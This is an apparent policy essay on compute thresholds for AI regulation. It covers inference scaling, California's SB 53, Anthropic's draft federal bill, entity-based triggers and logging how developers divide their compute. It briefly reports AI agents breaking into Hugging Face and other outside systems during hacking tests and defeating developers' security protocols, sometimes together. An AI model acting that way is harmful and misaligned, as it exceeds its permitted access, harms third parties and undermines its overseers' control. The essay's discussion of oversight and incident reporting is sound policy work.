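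Some effects of this scenario would make regulation easier. If each task needs 100 times the compute, the chips used to train a model can handle only 1% as many tasks when training ends. Stolen or openly published weights are also less useful to someone who can't afford to run them at full strength, so heavy inference would restore part of the compute barrier that published weights remove.

Ord finds the effects more ambiguous when developers use inference compute inside training. A developer could have a reasoning model write and check high-quality training data, then pre-train a larger model on it. If a shortage of good data had been holding pre-training back, the largest runs would start growing again and thresholds would work much as they did before.

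A developer could also use extra inference to improve a model's answers, train the model to produce those better answers directly, and then repeat the cycle. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its network guided a search through possible moves, the search played better than the network alone, and DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search. After 40 days, the network with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, it reached 3,055, about professional level.

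Success in most work is harder to judge than a win in Go. Ord says the cycle may stall quickly in language models or require years of engineering. If it worked, a company could improve a model greatly before anyone outside knew. Ord wrote that the European threshold leads to oversight only once a model is deployed. The Commission's later guidelines help by requiring notice before a large run, although a developer that never offers the model in Europe may not have to give notice. Ord proposes requiring developers to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

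He claims that scaling inference in deployment would "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* has a more cautious version of the claim, that this scaling would "potentially undermine" such measures.

### Testing the thresholds against data

Eighteen months later, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's first scenario in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. During a fellowship at MIRI, he examined whether the limits in MIRI's proposed international halt could remain effective despite inference scaling. He matched benchmark runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of four tests, he grouped the runs by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He repeated this for models with different amounts of training compute.

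For models from every half-year he examined, scores levelled off as tokens increased. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget. He concludes that top performance still requires both training and inference compute, so training thresholds remain useful.

Extra inference could still replace some training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference makes up for one order less training, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Both figures fit the earlier estimate of one to two orders.

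An exchange rate of 1.4 also matches Ord's rule, because 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.7. The two estimates agree on how much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training, but differ on how much training can be replaced in total. A developer with a model trained at 10^24 FLOP could apparently match one trained at 10^25 by using 14 to 25 times the tokens. That would be enough to get around the European threshold, even if the developer could not match a model trained at 10^27.

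The comparison pools models of different ages, so some of the advantage of high training compute may come from newer methods. Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day, reduces this problem. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit more from extra inference on harder tasks, which are probably the tasks that worry regulators most.

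His evidence for plateaus is weaker than it looks because it comes from single runs of mostly question-and-answer tests. He did not measure repeated sampling, which raised o1's score from 74% to 93%. AISI let models use tools, correct mistakes and continue for millions of tokens, and several of its curves were still rising when the budget ran out. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that the number of tokens a model can use before its score peaks has generally grown. He warns that training compute is only an estimate for most closed models, and that he had too little data to tell whether the exchange rate was changing.

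He found only circumstantial evidence on Ord's second scenario. Developers increasingly train small models on large amounts of data, which makes it cheaper to run the models and to generate training data. Models have shrunk by a little over 40% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. This trend doesn't show that any company is running AlphaGo Zero's cycle on a language model.

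### Why GPT-5 took less training than GPT-4.5

A developer can also change the balance between stages of training. Before GPT-5, each numbered GPT model took about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that continuing this pattern would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. Instead, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and outperformed it on many useful tasks.

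Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made additional post-training unusually valuable from about September 2024, when post-training typically used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

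Suppose a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The new methods could match its overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had while competitors were catching up. These are outsiders' inferences, since OpenAI did not publish either model's training compute.

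Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total, which is too little to matter much for a threshold. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and the next tenfold increase would multiply the total by more than five. Training compute would then rise again. A rule that includes post-training, as the European one does, would count that increase, while a rule limited to pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would miss it.

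The size of the final run was also a poor guide to OpenAI's overall activity. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. A government that received reports only on training runs might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down, while reports on its clusters would have shown the opposite.

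### What ten million tasks add up to

If capability depends increasingly on inference, a government might monitor total compute instead of the size of training runs. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, assuming two operations per parameter.

| Amount of work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One token | 2 × 10^11 |
| One task of a million tokens | 2 × 10^17 |
| Ten million such tasks | 2 × 10^24 |

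An H100 chip running at 10% of its rated speed, a cautious assumption for inference, takes about 33 minutes to complete a single task, which no cloud company would notice. Ten million such tasks take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

The total is more visible when the work must be done quickly, because it then takes more chips. Ten million tasks would occupy only about 630 H100s if spread over a year, 7,700 if done in a month, and about 230,000 if done in a day. A service that handled ten million of these tasks every day would use 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If its chips were all at one site, their combined speed would be more than twice the threshold at which the US order required a cluster report.

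This supports the reply that aggregate compute stays informative when the size of a training run does not. Lennart Heim argues along these lines in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He agrees that inference scaling could greatly increase demand for compute, and asks whether Chinese developers have enough chips to serve their models to many users. By the same arithmetic, an official who knew that a company owned 100,000 H100s could calculate that it can complete at most about 4 million of these tasks a day, or 86,000 if each needs 50 million tokens. This would help the official judge how much work AI could take over, or how large an automated research effort the company could run.

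Aggregate compute can reveal mass use of a capability, but misuse by a few people wouldn't stand out from ordinary traffic. For example, a cyberattack that takes 50 million tokens would take this model 10^19 FLOP, or about 28 chip-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the chips would cost less than $60.

Falling costs weaken the reply further. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index falls by a median factor of 73 a year. The rate is very uncertain. One weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, mostly because o1 was expensive, and leaving out the group of models that includes o1 reduces it to 27. These estimates are based on prices, so they partly reflect cheaper chips. But if the number of operations needed fell by only a factor of ten each year, a day's work that needs 230,000 chips now would need 2,300 in two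 years.

Some of this computation may happen outside data centres. Epoch AI observes in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that open models small enough to run on a personal computer are close behind the frontier, and expects new capabilities to be widely available in less than a year. Cluster reports and cloud records would not cover people running those models at home.

The reply is stronger for the leading companies, because they can use cheaper inference to attempt longer tasks. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. For our example model, a billion-token task uses 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so ten thousand of them use the same 2 × 10^24. As long as the most valuable work needs this much inference, the companies doing most of it will need large clusters. Governments can therefore learn about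 the scale of the most demanding work from aggregate compute, but each year they can learn less from it about who has any particular capability.

### Proposals to govern inference

Ord suggests keeping the thresholds useful by adding a lower one. The ordinary duties would apply to models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to those pre-trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP if post-training had prepared them to use a lot of inference compute. This would cover R1, whose base model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But officials would have to decide what counts as preparing a model for heavy inference, and Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Because nearly every leading developer now makes reasoning models, the rule might amount to a general threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

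The alternative is to regulate inference where it happens. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty mechanisms for doing this, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari points out that the European, US and British schemes based on training compute do not cover inference. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, including several that would give officials better data, rely on technology already in commercial use.

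| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request, including reasoning tokens | In commercial use | How much work each task and customer requires |
| Recording the region that served a request | In commercial use | Where the provider sent the work, but not which chips ran it |
| Identifying accounts and keeping request logs | In commercial use | Who was responsible |
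| Logging which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active | Two to three years away | What kind of work the model was doing |
| Running the model in secure hardware that certifies it | Two to three years away | Whether the provider ran the model it claims |
| Measuring the energy used per request | Speculative | Power use by task or customer |

"In commercial use" means that a provider sells or uses the underlying technology, not that a government could rely on the results. Providers count tokens, for instance, because they charge by the token. Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second person checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

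Token counts would supply the inference data that the proposed US cloud rule left out. A provider could report a customer's monthly total for each model without disclosing any questions or answers. More detailed monitoring might catch the $60 cyberattack that totals miss, but it would require examining what individual people ask. Ansari notes that privacy is a more serious problem for inference than for training, where a regulator deals with a few very large runs.

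Most of these mechanisms also depend on the company running the model. Ansari rated each against opponents ranging from an ordinary user to a government running its own models, and found none adequate against such a government. His ratings cover models served by large commercial providers, so they are of little use for judging open models on private hardware. The people most likely to hide heavy inference could therefore avoid the records, though a very large data centre would still need chips and electricity that outsiders can look for.

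## California's 10^26 threshold and the Claude models of 2026

California put the 10^26 threshold into state law in September 2025, eight months after President Trump rescinded the federal order that had introduced it. The law, SB 53, took effect in 2026. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the threshold excludes some of the frontier models the law was written to cover.

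### Two lines, one in operations and one in dollars

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material changes the developer made to an earlier model. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

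| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year | No | Yes |
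| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model, including the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes |

Few companies are likely to pass the 10^26 threshold while earning less than $500 million. Performing 10^26 operations costs about $140 million on H100 chips rented at $2 an hour each and running at 40% of their rated speed. Such a company is probably a well-funded start-up with few customers, or a research laboratory with no product.

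SB 53 uses compute only as a trigger, and none of the reports in the table has to state how much compute a model took. The rescinded US order would have given officials information about each large training run, and the European Commission receives a numerical estimate of compute. But a Californian developer that believes its model is below 10^26 doesn't have to tell anyone or show its calculation.

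The duties also apply model by model, even though the law's definitions refer to developers. A company with one model above 10^26 and five below has to publish risk assessments only for the one above. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is just as narrow, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model.

### How the number became hard to change

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that Newsom objected mainly to the bill covering all large models regardless of risk. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they agreed that size should not be the only test. According to Jackson, they also wanted lawmakers to consider risk evaluations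 and a model's "downstream footprint". The legislature still kept compute as the test for models and added revenue as a test for companies.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature removed that power in September 2025, along with several other provisions, to answer the bill's opponents. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators also:

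- raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million;
- took out general-purpose models below the compute threshold;
- dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The law requires a review by the state's Department of Technology in place of the Attorney General's power. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

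These criteria conflict. A developer can estimate training compute before a run, but outsiders can rarely verify it. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for a company that publishes audited accounts.

The Department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass as a bill. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 became law. By then, even at the low estimate of efficiency gains, a capability that took 10^26 operations in September 2025 would take less than a tenth as many. The Attorney General could probably have acted sooner. There was a reasonable argument for removing the power, since the official who enforces the law would also have been deciding whom to enforce it against. But the legislature could have given the power to another agency and chose not to.

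New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, describes both laws as inspired by California's SB 53. A definition that becomes outdated in California may therefore fail in all three states at about the same time.

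### What McCandlish's statement would mean

The statement is plausible. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations would have used about 30 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and Anthropic could have applied over a year of newer methods to it. GPT-5 also probably took less training compute than the weaker model before it.

McCandlish's claim is still weak evidence. He gave no figures for individual models, so "most" leaves open whether the strongest Claude model was above the threshold. No outside organisation had checked the claim. He also didn't explain how Anthropic counted compute, and the method could make a large difference.

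SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the threshold, but it has no rule for synthetic data or for a larger model used as a teacher. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^25. The smaller model would apparently fall below the threshold, although producing it took seven times that much compute in total. The larger model would be a frontier model, and a large developer would have to send the state summaries of the risks from using it internally. Those summaries are confidential, so the public would see only the smaller model. McCandlish's statement does not indicate whether Anthropic works this way, and a count limited to released models would not reveal it.

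When a company says its own products fall outside a safety law, the admission is normally awkward, which is a reason to believe it. But this admission also helps Anthropic, which has drafted a federal bill with a threshold ten times lower. Evidence that the 10^26 threshold misses frontier models supports that bill. The admission also flatters Anthropic by implying that it gets more from its compute than its rivals do.

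If the statement is accurate under California's way of counting compute, the state does not require Anthropic to produce risk assessments for most of its 2026 models. If none of its models had crossed 10^26, and it had not begun a training run that would, Anthropic would not be a frontier developer under SB 53. The practical loss may be small so far, because the leading companies published safety reports before any law required them. But a company can shorten or drop a voluntary report at any time, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements would not apply to what it said about models below the threshold.

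### The hacking incidents and the November report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during testing. Newsom responded on September 18 with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to agents defeating their developers' security protocols, sometimes by working together. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked state agencies for recommendations by mid-November on topics including outside evaluators and the reporting of a wider range of incidents.

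The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to McCandlish, it criticizes California's reliance on the 10^26 threshold because this leaves incidents such as the Hugging Face breach outside the law. McCandlish is an interested party, though, and the official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), instead emphasizes state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives a longer list, including reporting more kinds of incident, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and disclosing the compute companies use to automate AI development. Neither list includes a new compute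 threshold.

The wording of SB 53 suggests that compute was at most half the problem. Before a developer has to report an incident, the model must be above 10^26 and the incident must be "critical". An incident is critical if it is one of the following:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which the law defines as a single incident with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
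- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and the law firm Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in could therefore be reportable only as deception, and a lawyer for OpenAI could dispute almost every part of that definition. CalMatters describes the bar for reporting as high and doesn't mention the deception category.

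If California had only lowered the threshold to 10^25, it might still have received no report. If it had only changed the definition of an incident and kept the threshold at 10^26, it would have received reports about some models and missed others, perhaps including most Claude models. The state needs both changes to be sure of hearing about the next such incident, but for serious, non-lethal hacking, the definition matters more than the compute threshold.

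The summary also says that all AI companies should follow the state's baseline standards, which could make the compute threshold less important. But a press release is a poor guide to the final legal definition, and a rule that literally applied to every AI company would cover thousands of harmless ones. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will influence what becomes law.

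### Anthropic's draft bill and the start-ups

Anthropic shared its draft federal bill privately with members of Congress in the autumn of 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill's main requirements are that developers test models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. The Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only for a foreseeable, near-term risk on about the scale that California defines as catastrophic. The bill would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

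The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The European Union already uses the same threshold. Baker Botts adds a condition about company size, taken from a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion.

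David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked the draft on October 17. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) paraphrases him as arguing that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. He also argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, which would protect the large ones from competition.

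He is right that 10^25 is within a start-up's reach. A run of that size costs about $14 million at the rental price used earlier. If every company above that line had to hire outside evaluators and write safety plans, the burden would be much heavier for smaller companies. A hypothetical compliance cost of $3 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $30 million and 0.6% for one earning $500 million.

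The condition on revenue or research spending largely resolves this objection, provided the bill contains it. A start-up earning $30 million and spending $50 million on research would be exempt, however large its model. But the bill is an early private draft, and its wording may differ from the June framework. Sacks also has some reason to say "eventually", because fixed dollar amounts cover more companies as an industry grows. Congress could raise the amounts to match that growth. A company that earns over $500 million a year from AI can probably afford an evaluator in any case.

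### Conflicting figures for the same frontier

McCandlish puts some frontier models below 10^26, while Sacks puts leading models from the same year at about 10^27, more than ten times as high.

Both men could be right if they mean different companies, or if the largest Claude model is an exception to "most". They could also be counting different things. For instance, only one figure might include the compute used to generate training data. Or one of them could be wrong. EconoTimes gives no source for the 10^27 figure, and Sacks has a reason to prefer a high one, since it makes 10^25 look absurdly low.

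Public data don't settle the question. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $140 million per 10^26 operations, that would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^26 operations or seven of 10^27. Much of the money must have gone to serving customers and running experiments, so Anthropic could have trained its models at either scale. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models don't help much either, because it partly infers undisclosed compute from performance, which assumes the disputed link between the two.

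The dispute discredits the threshold if equally capable models really range from under 10^26 to 10^27, because 10^26 then fails to separate frontier models from the rest. A threshold of 10^25 would catch the efficient frontier models, but also a great many ordinary ones. If the figures differ only because the two men count compute differently, 10^26 may be working well enough, and the problem is that the law doesn't define the count precisely.

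The case for reporting is stronger because it holds under all of these explanations. An official with each developer's figures, and the method behind them, could tell which explanation was correct. Without that information, California's Department of Technology has to recommend a new definition of "frontier model" based on two claims, one from a company with a bill before Congress and one from an opponent of that bill. The law requires the Department to consult industry and academics, but the provision on the review gives it no power to demand training figures.

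The dispute is good evidence that officials need compute reports, and moderately good evidence that 10^26 should not be the only trigger. California could get these reports through a fairly small amendment requiring any company above the revenue threshold to report the training compute of every model it releases, including those below 10^26. The companies already know the figures, and the state could keep them confidential, as it does with reports on internal use.

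### Rules based on the company

That amendment would be an entity-based trigger. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for such triggers in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. They argue that many of the risks come from how a developer operates as a whole, including how it protects its systems and uses unreleased models, and that rules about a single model deal with this badly. They suggest basing the trigger on something like spending on AI research. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such rules would cover.)

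SB 53 and the Anthropic framework both use an entity condition to narrow a compute threshold. A pure entity-based rule would drop the threshold and cover everything a qualifying company builds. The table illustrates the difference with five invented models. The first three belong to a company with $20 billion in AI revenue, the fourth to a start-up with $30 million, and the last to a laboratory with no revenue and $150 million in research spending. The table assumes that the rule combining an entity condition with a compute threshold applies to one model at a time, as California's does.

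| Model | SB 53, full duties | 10^25 plus revenue or spending | Revenue or spending alone | 10^25 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's biggest model, 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Its efficient frontier model, 6 × 10^25 | No | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Its small distilled model, 5 × 10^24 | No | No | Covered | No |
| Start-up's ordinary model, 2 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Covered |
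| Small laboratory's very capable model, 5 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |

If McCandlish is right, several Claude models are in the second row, where only California's rule fails. The entity-based rule also covers the distilled model, and it would still cover the large company if its next model used half as much training compute and far more inference. The start-up that worries Sacks has no obligations under the entity-based rule. Companies know last year's revenue before they plan this year's training, so they would also know in advance whether the rule applied to them.

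An entity-based rule must limit which of a company's products count. A large retailer that trains models to recommend shoes may easily exceed $500 million in revenue, which is presumably why Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. That creates accounting problems, because a company that adds an AI assistant to its office software can assign much of the subscription price to either part. "Research" spending is similarly flexible. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting all revenue, including that of affiliates, but it can do so only because its compute threshold already excludes such retailers.

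The last row is the most serious weakness. A developer with little money can still build something dangerous, especially if it copies a stronger model or reuses published methods. Anthropic was already one of the better-known developers of advanced models in 2023, but You's analysis puts its spending on compute and infrastructure that year at $433 million. Even with researchers' salaries added, it probably spent less than $1 billion on research. A rule with that threshold might well have missed Anthropic, unless its revenue had been high enough.

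Like compute thresholds, entity-based triggers therefore depend on dangerous capabilities being expensive to develop. They can still cover a leading company when the estimate for a single training run is wrong, because the company spends far more on experiments than on any final run. But a follower can skip most of the experiments. If the cost of matching a given capability falls threefold a year, a project that needs $1 billion today will need about $110 million in two years, and a fixed spending threshold will miss it just as a fixed compute threshold would.

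The California legislature recognised this gap in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. For now, the law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it. Requiring every developer to report them would cost a small company almost nothing until an incident occurred. But the reports would alert the state only after an incident. To find the small laboratory's model earlier, officials would have to test capable models as they appear, regardless of how much their developers earn or spend.

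## Reporting how developers divide their compute

A developer's largest training run uses part of its compute. The rest goes to experiments, to AI agents that write code for its researchers, and to customers. Several proposals from 2026 would have developers report this division, so that a government could see how a company uses its chips as well as the size of its largest run. Looking only at training runs would have given a misleading picture of OpenAI's research in 2025.

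Most of these proposals stem from a worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. An outsider can roughly judge the effort going into human research by counting researchers, but with AI agents the effort depends on how many a company runs and how fast they work, both of which depend on compute.

### Acting before the evidence is in

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI research, which roughly means being able to slow it down. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responded in August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which found the evidence mixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had made a simple forecast that AI would do over 99% of AI research tasks by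 2032. Anthropic's tests suggested that capabilities had begun improving faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up.

Fist and colleagues therefore looked for policies that would be worth having whichever forecast turned out right. They made 23 "low-regret" recommendations, which they also published in a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. (Tim Fist also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, so he was already sympathetic to compute monitoring.) They want every policy to meet five criteria:

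1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

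The third criterion is the closest to regret as defined earlier, the gap between a policy's result and the best available one. But it covers only the scenario in which the danger never arrives, and doing nothing would easily meet it. A robust policy must also help enough if the danger does arrive. For compute data, that depends on what officials could learn from the data and how they could act on what they learned.

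Ten of the recommendations deal with transparency or with monitoring and controlling compute.

| No. | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Companies voluntarily publish information about AI progress and the automation of their research |
| 2 | Congress requires transparency about risk management, incidents and the behaviour companies train into models, and protects whistleblowers |
| 7 | Government and industry form a consortium to develop ways of verifying how someone uses compute |
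| 8 | The consortium provides shared hardware for testing these methods |
| 9 | It offers prizes, including a contest in which teams try to break mock agreements without getting caught |
| 10 | It coordinates construction of a data centre whose work outsiders can verify |
| 11 | Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, pay for work on verification |
| 12 | Intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it |
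| 16 | Congress and the Commerce Department close gaps in export controls on AI chips |
| 18 | The Commerce Department keeps track of who buys US chips and maintains a registry |

As part of its first recommendation, the Institute for Progress wants each company to publish how much compute it uses for pre-training, for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, for other post-training, for research that isn't training, and for commercial inference. It also wants companies to publish the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. The federal government collected some broadly similar information in 2024 but never finished the rule that would have required regular reports.

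The Institute for Progress would not make any of this compulsory. Its second recommendation reserves legal duties for subjects more closely tied to risk. It points to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Hashim writes in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* that larger developers would also need an independent compliance audit every year. Officials would not learn from any of these requirements how a company divides its compute.

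Voluntary reporting fits badly with the fourth criterion because a company that publishes its breakdown reveals its priorities to secretive rivals without learning theirs. Compulsory reporting would treat all companies alike. The fifth criterion is a better argument for restraint, since officials could misuse detailed knowledge of companies' research. But the Institute for Progress accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government, and requiring companies to report their breakdowns confidentially would be a modest extension of that.

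The Commerce Department has since acted on one gap in chip controls. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule of November 16, 2026, that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about four months. A data centre that won't answer questions about its customers counts as a potential violator. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, whose foreign customers the unfinished cloud rule of 2024 would have covered. ChinaTalk is unsure that the department will enforce the new rule.

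### From one figure to a log of every job

California's proposal is narrower and would be compulsory. The state's November report recommends that developers disclose the compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

A single figure for "automation" is hard to define. Suppose an AI agent uses 1,000 chip-hours to plan an experiment and write its code, then starts a job that takes 50,000 chip-hours. The developer could report 1,000, because that is what the agent used, or 51,000, because no person started the job. If a human approved the experiment with one click, the developer could argue for either figure. The state would have to decide which compute counts before it could compare two companies.

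*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes records that would let officials calculate both figures. Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours (another name for chip-hours). Every entry would give the type of chip, the time, and details that depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and data, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents that it started |
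| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training |
| Internal use of models | The same details, plus any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the number of tokens, and which work it monitors |

The company would also keep transcripts of what models read and wrote, except where a customer's agreement forbids it. An auditor could follow the links between entries to trace the 50,000-hour experiment back to the agent that started it.

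The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because a newer chip does more work in an hour. It would sort the work into "capabilities" and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They illustrate the result with an invented company:

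| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% |
| Serving customers, and training on the results | 2% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In a companion picture, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without pacing, probably because that share includes the customer work that feeds into training. With pacing, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%. No real company has confirmed figures like these, although the Institute for Progress says that leading AI companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve existing ones commercially.

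The effect on research depends on how much compute the company has. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has 336 million GPU-hours every two weeks. A 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 69 million GPU-hours if the chips run at 40% of their rated speed. Capabilities research would get enough compute for about three such runs every two weeks without pacing and one with it, so a paced company of that size could still do a great deal of research.

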